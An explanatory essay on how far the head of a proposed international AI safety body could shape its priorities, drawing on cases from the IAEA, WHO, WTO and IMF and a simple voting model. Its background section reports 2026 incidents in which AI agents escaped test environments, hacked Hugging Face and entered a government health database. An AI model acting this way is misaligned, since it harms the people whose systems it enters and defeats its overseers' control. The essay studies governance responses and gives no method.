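# How much the head of an international AI safety body would shape its priorities

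## What would an international AI safety body do, and what would its head decide?

An international AI safety body would let states jointly oversee the most capable AI systems, known in the industry as frontier models. As of December 2026, no organisation has the power to inspect these systems worldwide, but politicians, scholars and company executives have been proposing such a body since 2023. They mostly worry that someone might use a powerful model to make a biological weapon or attack a country's computer networks, or that a model might act against the wishes of the people running it in ways they cannot stop. Both dangers cross borders, and a government gains little by restraining its own companies if other governments do nothing.

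Almost every international organisation has a top official who runs it day to day, such as the UN's secretary-general, the International Monetary Fund's managing director or the World Health Organization's director-general. Political scientists call these officials executive heads. An AI safety body would have one too. States have good reason to quarrel over the appointment if that person could do a great deal to decide which dangers the body looks into. Otherwise, they would do better to focus on its mandate and funding.

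### Where matters stand in late 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes the most concrete request so far. A group of leaders and ministers headed by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president published it on 21 September 2026. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution", which does not commit them to creating one. The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, that governments fix in advance as the point where special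 measures begin.

Twenty countries and the European Commission were on the first list of signatories. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had signed by the next day, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies make nearly all the leading models.

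The reasons emerged on 23 September, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. As background to the meeting, De Mooij (2026), in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, recounts that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. De Mooij also recounts that on the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, nonetheless warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The US government has preferred a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading companies, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier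 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed as a path toward self-regulation. The United States also has a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents, and China promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization.

No international AI safety body has been set up since September. On 9 November President Macron gathered leaders and executives in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including three of the September absentees, France, Japan and the UK. (The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six states, without Japan or the UK, but the Dutch government's list is probably more reliable.) The signatories committed only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and said that no single actor, including an international organisation, can manage all the risks.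 The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. Three days later, the UK and Norway promised closer dialogue on AI governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also does not mention a new organisation.

On 24 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, an inclusive framework for managing AI risks (Benton, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). Guterres has favoured an international AI agency since 2023, but he is an executive head himself and has no authority to create one. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so any follow-up falls to his successor.

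### Four kinds of body

People who say they want an international AI body often want quite different things, and what the head would decide differs accordingly.

A scientific panel is the mildest version of such a body. It reports what researchers know to governments and makes no rules. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, recommended the climate panel, the IPCC, as an inspiration. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI. The head of a panel would have a large say in which questions it takes up, whom it asks to write, and how bluntly its summary describes a danger.

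A standard setter writes common rules or test methods for governments and companies to adopt. Afina and Lewis's other example, the International Telecommunication Union, does this for radio and telecoms. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International AI Agency that would mainly be a standard setter. It would support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, keep a global evidence base, help governments build up their regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about risks. It would not license every model. Its head would choose which standards to draft first, who sits in the drafting groups and which countries get help soonest.

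A verification agency checks, through inspections or other evidence, that states or companies keep to agreed rules. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that some proposals would have an AI agency monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. The head would decide which sites to inspect first, when a discrepancy is serious enough to take to the member states, and how to describe it to them.

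Afina and Lewis thought this could not work because nuclear weapons need particular materials, which leave traces that inspectors can measure, whereas AI is software, and open-source models spread freely. This is a strong objection to tracking finished models, but a much weaker one to inspecting the training of the largest models, which, as they acknowledged, takes supercomputers and heavy investment. They also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk. Since then, the incidents of 2026, though not catastrophes, have shown AI systems getting out of their makers' control.

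The most ambitious proposal is a joint laboratory. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, described an "Island", a highly secure facility where states would together do the research on superintelligence that they forbid everywhere else. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has backed a similar "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. As Wasil points out, the ban on outside research would itself need verification, so this plan includes the previous one. The head of the laboratory would set its research agenda, control who sees the results and have a say in when a system is safe enough to release. This power would be more direct than in the other proposals, because the head would make decisions about the models rather than about reports on them.

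The institution in the September call would combine standards with verification. It would also convene states when a model crosses a threshold, a function not drawn from any of the four. The signatories did not specify whether the head, a committee of scientists or a vote of the members would determine that a model had crossed it, and few choices in the eventual statute would have more effect on the head's influence. A head who can call the meeting alone controls when governments must pay attention, but not what they do at the meeting.

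### Who decides what in an international organisation

International organizations have much the same structure. An assembly of all the member states meets once a year or less. A smaller board of states meets more often and does most of the governing. The permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the work and is led by an executive head, who answers to the board and the assembly.

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has an assembly called the General Conference and a Board of Governors from 35 states. The Board appoints the director general to a four-year term, subject to the General Conference's approval. The director general hires and organises the staff under the Board's control. The director general also drafts the budget, which the Board revises and submits to the General Conference. The Conference either approves it or returns it to the Board with recommendations. Drafting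 the budget gives the director general some influence, but the head cannot spend dues that members refuse to pay.

Ordinary inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency do not require a vote. When a state without nuclear weapons joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it signs a safeguards agreement with the agency that sets out what inspectors may check, and the secretariat plans the visits. If the director general concludes that these visits are not enough, the agency can ask for a special inspection. If the state refuses, only the Board can insist that access is essential and urgent.

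The chemical weapons watchdog, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, differs here in a way that matters for drafting an AI statute. It also makes routine visits, but its head cannot initiate its most intrusive kind of inspection, the short-notice "challenge inspection". A member state must request one, and none did in the first quarter-century of the chemical weapons treaty.

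IAEA inspectors report suspected breaches to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board decides whether the state has broken its obligations and, if it has, reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Iran is the standard example. After Iranian dissidents exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors investigated, and the Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and took the case to the Security Council in 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, which the agency has no power to do. States therefore make the formal decisions, from appointing the head to imposing sanctions. Between those steps, the head influences what the secretariat examines, what reaches the Board, and in what form.

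### What counts as a priority

An organisation's priorities are whatever it devotes its staff, money, inspections and public attention to. Speeches are poor evidence of them. *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, spoke of a "common spirit of dedication" when he opened the General Conference in September 2026. Nobody could tell from that phrase whether any country would get more inspectors.

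The head's choices matter most where a mandate contains two aims that compete for the same money. The IAEA has to promote peaceful nuclear energy and also guard against its military use. Chesterman and Hall want their agency to help the world capture AI's benefits while reducing its risks. The September signatories likewise want stricter oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI. Under such a mandate, a head with a fixed budget has to choose, for example, between testing models for signs that they evade control and training regulators in countries that have none, and either choice would be lawful.

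An outsider can follow that choice through five kinds of record:

- Budget shares, by programme. Earmarked contributions, the voluntary money that a giver ties to a chosen purpose, need a separate column, because there the giver did the choosing.
- Posts: how many each programme has, how senior they are, and whether anyone is in them. A unit with twelve posts and seven vacancies is not a priority.
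- Inspections, by place and by days spent. Many are simply what the agreements require, so the telling figure is what the organisation does beyond that.
- Reports, meaning which subjects the secretariat writes up, how fast, and whether the result goes to the governing body or into a drawer.
- Public warnings: how early they come and whether they name a state or a company.

These need not change together. A new head could double the number of warnings about runaway models in a few months without reassigning any staff, and the press would probably see this as a change in priorities. Changes that follow a new appointment may also have other causes. If a serious accident with an AI system happened in the same year, the testing budget might have grown under any head. The leader effect is the part of a change that is due to who leads, which is what remains after subtracting the change that would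 have happened anyway. It is hard to measure because it requires estimating what would have happened anyway.

### Two opposed starting views

Many people who study international organisations start from the view that structure determines nearly everything these bodies do. Member states write the mandate, pay the dues and can refuse entry to inspectors, and the powerful ones decide what happens after a finding. Wasil's cases fit this view well. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in a 2015 agreement, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018 for domestic political reasons. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW did not officially investigate the allegation. It is hard to see what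 a more energetic director-general could have done about the first two cases.

Robert Cox, a Canadian political scientist who had worked for the International Labour Organization (ILO), took the other side in his 1969 essay *The executive head*, reprinted in Cox and Sinclair (1996). How well an international organisation is led, he wrote, "may prove to be the most critical single determinant" of how far its remit and powers expand. He started with Sir Eric Drummond, a British civil servant and the first secretary-general of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Albert Thomas, a French politician and the first director of the ILO. Thomas had very different ideas from Drummond about how to do such a job. The League failed in the late 1930s and the ILO apparently succeeded. Drummond seems to have thought that Thomas would have done no better at the League, because the nature of the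 job would have defeated him too.

This comparison is weak evidence. Neither man held the other's post, and the League had to deal with war between great powers while the ILO dealt with working conditions, so the contrast cannot show whether the person or the task made the difference. Cox hedged his own claim with "may prove", and it concerns how far an organisation's scope and authority grow, not what it does with the authority it has. Cox also reported that people disagreed about whether Thomas could have rescued the League, but agreed more readily that the ILO would have shrunk to a "technical information bureau" under Drummond's approach. This part of the comparison is more persuasive. It may be easier for a passive head to waste a mandate than for a forceful one to overcome the great powers.

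The two views also mostly concern different stages, so they conflict less than they first seem to. Wasil's cases are largely about what happens after a finding, when states decide whether to punish, while Cox was writing about how an organisation shapes itself beforehand. They do disagree about priorities, and that disagreement can be tested. Suppose an AI agency replaced a cautious head with a forceful one while its mandate, members and income stayed the same. If structure settles nearly everything, its budget shares, staff posts and inspections two years later would look much as they did before. If Cox was right, someone could tell from those figures alone that the head had changed.

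## By what means can a head change what an organisation works on?

A new head inherits a mandate, a budget and a staff, and answers to governments that can refuse most requests. The head can change budget shares and inspections only through particular powers of the office, which differ mainly in whose consent the head needs.

### Why governments leave the head any room

Many political scientists analyse this using principal-agent theory, which economists developed for cases such as shareholders and managers. A principal hands a task to an agent who has time, skill or credibility that the principal lacks. The agent then knows more about the work and may want something different. So the principal chooses the agent carefully, sets limits in advance, demands reports, and cuts funds or ends the contract if the agent departs from the task. In an international organisation, the member states are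 the principals and the secretariat under its head is the agent. The IMF's board, for example, has evaluated its managing director against agreed objectives every year since 2009 (Hall and Woods, 2016, *Effective Leadership in International Organisations*).

Monitoring and punishing a head take effort, because governments have to notice that the head has strayed, agree that it matters and collect enough votes to act. One member may also want what another regards as straying. The theory therefore implies that a head has most discretion where the members are divided and the work is hard to observe, and least where one member can punish alone.

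This explains when a head could get away with something, but not whether a skilful head gets further than a clumsy one. Nina Hall and Ngaire Woods address that question in *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations* (2018). They sort the limits on a head into three types. Legal-political constraints come from the charter and from what members will tolerate, resource constraints from money and the people who control it, and bureaucratic constraints from the staff and structure that the head inherits. Hall and Woods argue that heads can push back on all three, and illustrate this with earlier studies and interviews with heads and senior managers. These examples show that pushing back sometimes works, but not that it usually does. People who ran an organisation also have some reason to remember their own influence as large.

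### The levers, and who has to agree

In ordinary times, the head's most useful means of changing priorities is probably drafting the programme and budget. The head's staff write the first version and the members then decide, as at the IAEA. Similarly, the WHO's director-general prepares the estimates, the Executive Board comments on them, and the World Health Assembly, where every member has a vote, adopts them. Writing first helps the head because delegates have time to dispute only a few lines, and the rest usually pass as drafted.

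A broad mandate makes the drafting more powerful, and the WHO's is very broad. Its constitution lists 22 functions, from fighting epidemics to improving housing. The political scientist Michael Schechter, quoted in *Individual Leadership in Guiding Change in Global Governance Institutions* (Wouters and Odermatt, 2016), thought that the most successful heads often interpret their founding documents creatively. A published strategy can also steer budgets over a longer period. The Asian Development Bank adopted a 12-year framework in 2008, and a 2013 review found 80% of its work in the five core areas, according to *Effective Leadership in International Organizations* (Kabra, Taranova and colleagues). I would not put much weight on that figure, since a bank may well choose core areas where it already works.

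Few heads chair their own board. The IMF's managing director does, but can vote only to break a tie. Elsewhere an ambassador usually chairs, and the head has to work through private meetings, which only happen if the invited governments agree to come. Directors-general of the World Trade Organization (WTO) used to gather a few influential members in "green room" meetings, where they could broker deals and raise problems before the full membership met. The governments left out objected, and the meetings largely fell out of use. This account comes from Zaccaria (2023), *Institutional leadership during tough times*, a study of the WTO's head based mainly on 22 interviews with officials, government representatives and trade experts. Later directors-general had one less way to influence the WTO's work, although its charter had not changed.

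Heads usually appoint and promote staff under regulations that the members have adopted, without a vote on each name. Hiring changes an organisation slowly, because most of the staff are already there, but its effects can outlast the head. The training of IMF economists, for example, has affected the conditions on the Fund's loans. At the World Bank, a few people helped to reverse a policy. The Bank committed $32 million to tobacco growing in Tanzania, Zambia and Uganda in the 1970s, but in 1991 it stopped lending for tobacco production. *Balancing science and political economy* (Mukaigawara, Winters and colleagues, 2018) credits the reversal largely to a handful of staff. One of them, the economist Howard Barnum, argued that ordinary reasoning about efficient markets did not apply to an addictive product whose buyers did not know its dangers. So it matters a lot whom a head hires, but no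 president of the Bank seems to have planned this result, and a head cannot count on finding staff who will bring about the change he or she wants.

The WHO's director-general also has only partial control over hiring. The Board appoints the six regional directors in agreement with committees of the governments in each region, and the director-general must agree with each regional director on how to appoint the regional office's staff.

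The head of a scientific panel would choose what information reaches the members and how it is worded, often without needing anyone's consent. Members can limit this influence by keeping the secretariat small or its role narrow. Zaccaria found that the WTO's staff lack the full capacity to do independent research on policy priorities or reforms.

The quickest way for a head to influence what an organisation works on is to speak publicly, because no government has to approve a speech in advance. Some heads can also formally raise the alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts, and any displeasure among member countries comes after the decision.

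A head who raises voluntary money for a programme needs the donor's consent instead of the board's. When the World Bank revived its tobacco work under Jim Yong Kim, the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg Philanthropies each committed $5 million over three years to a trust fund. The Bank chairs the group that picks the countries, and both donors sit in it. The head gets a programme that the regular budget might never have paid for, but has to share decisions about what it does with the donors. The WHO has made the same bargain on a far larger scale.

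Finally, a head can often set up a new unit alone by moving posts within the secretariat, but members then decide whether it survives. The WHO's antibiotics department is an example. The first World Health Assembly had called for measures to spread antibiotic production, and under Brock Chisholm, the first director-general, the WHO hired an Indian scientist, Sahib Singh Sokhey, to help countries build public factories and share the technology freely. In 1951 it agreed with India and UNICEF to build a penicillin plant. By 1958 the plant was making enough for 70% of India's consumption, but the WHO programme had already ended. Barber (2024), in *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*, recounts that the United States, the largest donor, refused export licences for essential equipment and a visa for the chair of the expert committee, the Nobel laureate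 Ernst Chain. In 1953 the WHO's funds were cut drastically and the work passed to another UN office, which dropped the idea of open science and public factories. Barber's evidence of American obstruction is solid for the licences but more circumstantial for the budget cut.

### How much room a vote leaves

A small model shows when drafting, the first of these levers, is worth having. Suppose a five-member board must set an inspection budget, and the members' preferred figures, in millions, are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Between any two figures, each member prefers the one nearer its own. The head proposes a figure, which stands unless enough members agree on a different one.

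Suppose overturning the head's proposal takes four votes of five, and that four members want 4, 5, 7 and 9 while the fifth wants less than 4. Any proposal from 4 to 7 then survives. If the head proposes 3, four members want more and have the votes to get it. At 4, three members want more and one wants less, so no change can get four votes. The same is true of every figure up to 7, where three members want less and one wants more. At 8, four members want less, and the proposal falls.

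If overturning a proposal takes only three votes, the members who want 5, 7 and 9 can overturn a proposal of 4, and those who want 2, 4 and 5 can overturn a proposal of 6. Only 5 survives, because just two members want more and two want less. If overturning takes all five votes, any proposal from 2 to 9 survives.

Now compare a head who would like to spend 3 with one who would like to spend 10:

| Votes needed to overturn | Proposals that survive | Result if the head wants 3 | Result if the head wants 10 |
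|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 to 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 to 9 | 3 | 9 |

Under simple majority, changing the head does not change the budget. If four votes are required, it moves the budget by 3 million, and if five are required, by 6 million. Most of the argument about whether heads matter could be framed as a question of which row of this table a given organisation is in.

The head's room to choose also depends on how far the members disagree. If all five wanted 5, only 5 would survive under any of these rules. But under the four-vote rule, the range does not widen when the most extreme members become more extreme. If the member that wants 9 wanted 20 instead, the range would still end at 7.

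Who has to collect the votes matters just as much. I assumed that the head's figure stands unless the members overturn it. Suppose instead that the head's figure needs four votes to pass, and that last year's budget, say 5, continues if it fails. Only the members who want 7 and 9 would vote for 6, and only those who want 2 and 4 would vote for 4, so the budget stays at 5 whoever the head is. A demanding voting rule therefore protects a head whose proposals take effect by default, but makes it hard for a head who needs approval to change anything.

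Under simple majority, a head can change the result only by changing what members want, for example by giving them information, and this works only with some members. If the head uses a good inspection report to persuade the member that wants 5 to want 6, the budget becomes 6, but persuading the member that wants 9 to want 12 has no effect.

Members that pay a large share of the budget can influence what the head proposes without changing any votes. Suppose that, under the four-vote rule, the member that wants 2 pays 40% of the budget. Withholding dues would hurt its standing, so it does this only if the budget goes above 5. A proposal of 7 would still pass, but it would bring in only 60% of 7, or 4.2, while a proposal of 5 would bring in the full 5. A head who wants as many inspections as possible therefore proposes 5, and somebody reading the minutes would see no sign of pressure.

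A member that can block reappointment has a similar effect if the head wants a second term. If the member that wants 2 has this power, the head's best proposal is 4, the lowest figure that survives. In the last term, when the head cannot be reappointed anyway, the head can go back to 7. If the member that wants 9 can also block reappointment, moving towards one member's figure means offending the other, and the model no longer gives a single answer.

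Real boards trade votes across subjects and often settle a budget without voting, so the model's figures should not be taken as exact predictions. The model also covers only the total. Once the members have voted 5 million for inspections, someone still has to decide which sites the inspectors visit, and the head's freedom to shape that decision depends on how closely the members are watching.

### Three directors-general of the WHO

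The WHO had only two directors-general in its first 25 years. Chatham House's *The Role of the World Health Organization in the International System* describes the organisation in this period as cautious and technical. It ran campaigns against single diseases, above all malaria and smallpox, and avoided birth control for a decade or more because mainly Catholic member states objected.

Halfdan Mahler, a Danish doctor who had spent most of his career on the WHO's tuberculosis work, became head of the organisation in 1973. His priority was what he called "health for all", meaning basic care within everyone's reach rather than campaigns against one disease at a time. At first he relied on speech and information. His first annual report described the failure to promote basic health services as the most significant failure of both the WHO and its members. The WHO then sponsored *Health by the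 People* (1975), ten country case studies meant to spread successful examples of community care. Mahler had little choice but to persuade. According to *Visualising Primary Health Care*, he told regional advisers at a 1974 meeting that the WHO had "no right to impose on Governments".

Changes in the WHO's membership helped Mahler. It grew from 55 members in 1948 to 146 in 1977, mostly because colonies had become independent, and the new members wanted practical help. In 1976 the Assembly asked him to direct at least 60% of the regular budget to technical cooperation and services by 1980. In terms of the model, the middle of the membership had moved, and Mahler was proposing something close to what it now wanted. Even the 1978 Alma-Ata conference, which made primary care the route to health for all and is the event people most associate with him, was mainly a Soviet idea, and he at first opposed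 holding it.

The same is true to some extent of the essential medicines list, which the WHO first published in 1977 against strong opposition from drug companies. *Access to Medicines, Access to Markets* traces the list to a conflict between poorer countries and multinational companies over the cost of drugs. A model list was a clever choice. It bound nobody, so no company or government could veto it, but any health ministry could use it when deciding what to buy.

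When the WHO under Mahler came closer to regulating companies, it needed more consent from its members. In 1981 the Assembly adopted a code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes. The Executive Board had considered making the code binding, but weakened it to a recommendation in the hope of a unanimous vote. The United States still cast the only vote against it, arguing that the WHO should not regulate private industry.

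Mahler had less success with money and the field offices. By 1984 the Geneva Group, made up of eleven large contributors, had largely held the budgets of UN agencies, including the WHO, to zero real growth. Donors then paid for programmes they chose themselves, and UNICEF attracted many of them with a narrower package of measures such as vaccination and rehydration salts. In 1979 Mahler himself noted that the WHO's central organs had "little control over the bulk of the Organization's activities". So the documents and declarations of his years in office probably overstate how much the WHO's work changed.

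Hiroshi Nakajima, who led the WHO from 1988 to 1998, is harder to assess. Under him the WHO declared tuberculosis a global emergency in 1993, but Duck of Minerva's *The Passing of a Global Health Giant* notes that many people thought him unimaginative and blamed him for letting other organisations take the WHO's place. AIDS is the clearest example. Jonathan Mann, who had built up the WHO's AIDS programme, resigned in 1990 after falling out with Nakajima, and a joint UN programme took over the lead in 1996.

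Some of this would have happened under any director-general. By 1993 the WHO's regular budget had not grown in real terms for 12 years, and the World Bank was lending far more for health than the WHO could spend. Nakajima also lacked control of the regions. In 1993 UN inspectors recommended that the director-general nominate the regional directors, which would have removed the largest bureaucratic constraint on the office, but little came of the proposal. Still, his predecessor had also faced a frozen budget and independent regions, and had set the terms of debate in global health for a decade.

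Tobacco allows a better comparison, because WHO worked on it under all three directors-general. Under Mahler, WHO set up a small permanent programme in 1980, which wrote technical reports and helped to start World No Tobacco Day. Two American lawyers proposed an international agreement in 1993, and the Assembly voted in 1995, under Nakajima, to develop one. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, became director-general in 1998. According to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*, she quickly made tobacco and malaria the main focus of her tenure.

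Brundtland took several steps within about a year. She created a high-level unit, the Tobacco Free Initiative, under Derek Yach, and asked the other UN agencies to let the WHO lead on tobacco. An inter-agency task force followed in 1999, and the Assembly agreed that year to open formal negotiations. The unit led the negotiations through several difficult years. The Assembly adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it came into force in 2005.

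The Assembly's mandate was the same in 1996 as in 1998, so this is about as close to a fair test of a leader's effect as the WHO's history offers. I think it shows that Brundtland affected the tobacco treaty's timing and how hard the secretariat worked on it. It is less clear that the treaty depended on her. American courts had begun to find against tobacco companies, new studies had put the worldwide death toll much higher, and the World Bank was producing evidence that tobacco control made economic sense. Another head might have secured a treaty a few years later.

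Brundtland needed the member states' agreement to start the negotiations, and they wrote the terms of the treaty. For instance, the treaty lets a country stop short of a complete ban on tobacco advertising if its constitution protects it. The United States signed the treaty but did not ratify it.

### A head with few levers: the WTO

The WTO's director-general has less formal authority than the heads of the World Bank, the IMF or the WHO. The secretariat assists councils and committees of member states, and the members set the agenda and take most decisions by consensus. Zaccaria examined the effects of this limited authority when the United States attacked the Appellate Body, a panel of seven judges, with its own staff, that heard appeals in trade disputes. American officials had complained for years that the judges exceeded their powers, particularly by treating earlier rulings as precedent.

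Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general until 2013, took the complaints seriously. He planned to reshuffle the Appellate Body's staff and limit the number of assistants, partly as a signal to the judges. The Body's own officials were outraged, and China and EU countries accused him of exceeding his role. He had to drop the plan, even though it concerned only staffing, which the head decides in most organisations.

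His successor, Roberto Azevêdo, stayed neutral. When the Trump administration pressed him in 2018 to dismiss the director of the Appellate Body's staff, he replied that he could not interfere without a consensus of members. He began high-level consultations only in late 2019, when the Body was about to run out of judges. The consultations failed, and the Body stopped hearing appeals that December.

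An active head and a passive one thus got much the same result, which suggests that the office mattered more than the person. The comparison is imperfect because Lamy acted before the United States had decided to disable the Body, and nobody knows what he would have done in 2018. Zaccaria also blames Azevêdo's lack of initiative, for example in not building support for the Body in public. Earlier directors-general had been bolder. Lamy and Renato Ruggiero would telephone presidents and prime ministers directly, although they were expected to go through the members' representatives first. The Body is also an unusually hard case for a head, because the members had deliberately insulated the judges from the rest of the organisation.

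The WTO's staff do influence technical matters. The ambassadors who chair negotiations change every year, while the officials who help them draft stay on and know the issues. But the staff have this influence only as long as members see it as assistance, and a dispute over the judges' powers was too political for members to see it that way.

The Appellate Body had very wide discretion because its rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner of the case, agreed to reject them (see the last row of the table). Appointing judges, however, required every member's consent. The United States could not overturn the rulings alone, so it blocked new appointments.

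## How much do decisions change when the head changes?

The comparisons of Mahler with Nakajima and of Lamy with Azevêdo each involve two people and a few decisions. To measure a head's effect properly, a researcher needs an organisation that has made the same kind of decision hundreds of times under several heads, with records that outsiders can count. The International Monetary Fund comes closest. It lends to governments short of foreign currency, and in return they promise to change their policies. The loan documents list each of these promises, called conditions. South Korea accepted three conditions in 1983, and Ukraine accepted 58 in 1997.

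Some IMF loan conditions bind a government more tightly than others. The government has to carry out a "prior action" before the IMF approves the loan, and it has to meet a "performance criterion" to receive the next instalment. Missing a "benchmark" or an "indicative target" does not automatically stop the payments.

### Does a left-wing managing director ask for less?

In *Partisan Technocrats*, Copelovitch and Rickard (2021) tested whether the politics of the IMF's managing director affect the loan conditions borrowers have to accept. They looked at loan conditions on labour, such as public sector pay cuts, pension reforms, privatisation and looser rules on dismissing workers, because left and right usually disagree about these.

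The data cover up to 197 IMF loans to 63 countries from 1983 to 2012, although the tables of results cover at most 44 countries. All were crisis loans on ordinary terms, not the cheap long-term loans that the IMF makes to poor countries. Copelovitch and Rickard counted the labour conditions in each loan, then calculated a weighted total in which a prior action counts as three, a performance criterion as two, and a benchmark or target as one. The average loan had about one labour condition and a weighted score of 1.5.

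Copelovitch and Rickard measured each managing director's politics by the percentage of his or her former party's last manifesto before the appointment that supports left-wing economic policies. Christine Lagarde, a minister in a conservative French government, scores 7.23, the lowest of the six heads in the period. Michel Camdessus, a French Socialist, scores 13.04. The highest score goes to Rodrigo de Rato, who had been economy minister for Spain's conservative Partido Popular. Copelovitch and Rickard defend this on the grounds that Spanish conservatives have historically been more liberal than French or German ones, but it suggests that a manifesto is a rough guide to what one politician thinks. The result held when they instead used a simple label for heads with ties to a left-wing party, which de Rato does not get, and when they used a narrower list of labour conditions that other researchers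 had compiled.

Loans had fewer labour conditions when the head's score was further to the left. Copelovitch and Rickard report that moving from Lagarde's score to Camdessus's lowers the predicted number of labour conditions from 4.01 to 2.48. Both figures seem too high, given an average of about one condition per loan. The drop of 1.53 also equals the estimated coefficient, 0.263, multiplied by the 5.81-point gap between the two scores. In a negative binomial regression, the type of model they used, the coefficient applies to the logarithm of the number of conditions, not to the number itself. The two predictions are therefore probably logarithms that they reported as counts.

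On the usual reading of such a model, each extra point to the left multiplies the expected number of labour conditions by about 0.77, so a shift of 5.81 points cuts it by about 78%. The standard error allows a cut of anywhere from about 42% to 92%. For a loan with one labour condition, a 78% cut amounts to less than one condition. The evidence is weaker for binding conditions alone, where the estimate is based on 102 loans to 18 countries and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

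The standard error probably understates the uncertainty, because it treats each loan as a separate piece of evidence, when only six people held the office. Camdessus held it for 13 of the 30 years. If chance alone determined which of the six had the fewest labour conditions on average, the two Socialists, Camdessus and Dominique Strauss-Kahn, would still take the two lowest places one time in 15, since there are 15 ways to pick two people out of six. Researchers usually want a probability below one in 20 before they rule out chance, so even a perfect split between Socialists and the rest would fall short, however many loans each of them approved.

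Copelovitch and Rickard also looked briefly at the World Bank. Its programmes included an average of 8.4 labour market conditions a year under Robert Zoellick, a Republican president's nominee, and four in 2013 under Jim Yong Kim, a Democratic president's nominee. The difference fits their argument, but a single year under Kim is very little evidence.

### Two loans to Greece

Greece took two IMF loans within two years, under heads with opposite politics. Strauss-Kahn had argued for government spending to fight the financial crisis and had brought the IMF closer to the International Labour Organization. The 2010 loan, which he oversaw, had four labour conditions, none of them binding. The 2012 loan, under Lagarde, had eleven, and labour conditions made up 41% of its binding conditions. Because both loans went to Greece, the difference can't be due to anything about the country that stayed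 the same over those two years.

But a great deal did change. The first loan was a standby arrangement, the IMF's normal tool for a short crisis, and the second was an extended arrangement, a longer loan for countries that need structural reforms. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) estimates that extended loans generally come with conditions in about 18% more policy areas, which could explain a small part of the rise from four to eleven. The second programme also came with a write-down of 53.5% on Greek debt held by private investors. Lenders who have just accepted losses might well want stronger promises, whoever runs the IMF.

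By 2012 the first programme had failed to get Greece borrowing from private investors again, so everyone involved had reason to try something different. The IMF was also negotiating alongside the European Commission and the European Central Bank, whose preferences counted too. Talks on the second programme had begun while Strauss-Kahn was still in office, so the loan was not purely Lagarde's. Copelovitch and Rickard note that insider accounts credit Strauss-Kahn's advocacy for much of the debt write-down.

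Eleven is also the highest number of labour conditions in the entire sample. Greece's 2012 loan was about as atypical as any the IMF made in those three decades, so the pair illustrates the statistical result but adds little evidence for it. These two loans alone can't show how many of the seven extra conditions, if any, were due to the head's politics.

### Why the head's own effect is hard to isolate

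Heads of international organisations are not assigned at random, as patients are in a medical trial, so organisations with different kinds of heads may also differ in other ways. The best evidence of this selection is in *Glass Ceilings, Glass Walls, and Glass Cliffs* (Lee, Jackson and Lipscy, 2025), which covers 2,030 heads of 400 international organisations between 1966 and 2019. Women were heavily under-represented, even compared with national politics, and an organisation's field affected its chances of having a woman in charge. The paper found less support for the popular idea that organisations turn to women after a scandal or crisis. Because the kind of person in the post depends on the kind of organisation, a simple comparison between organisations would mix the effects of the two.

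The greater difficulty is that the states may have changed their own priorities before choosing a new head. On the five-member board from the previous section, the middle member's figure won under simple majority whoever the head was. Suppose an election in that member's country brings in a government that wants 7 million instead of 5 million. The budget will now be 7 million. If the members also replace a head who wanted 5 million with one who wants 7 million, an outsider will see the budget rise just after a more ambitious head arrives. The budget will match what each head wanted, even though the leader effect is zero.

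Across 28 economies since 2000, inflation has been higher and more volatile under central bank governors whose appointments were politically motivated. But a government that wants low interest rates would appoint such a governor and would also put pressure on any other governor, so it is unclear how much the governor contributed.

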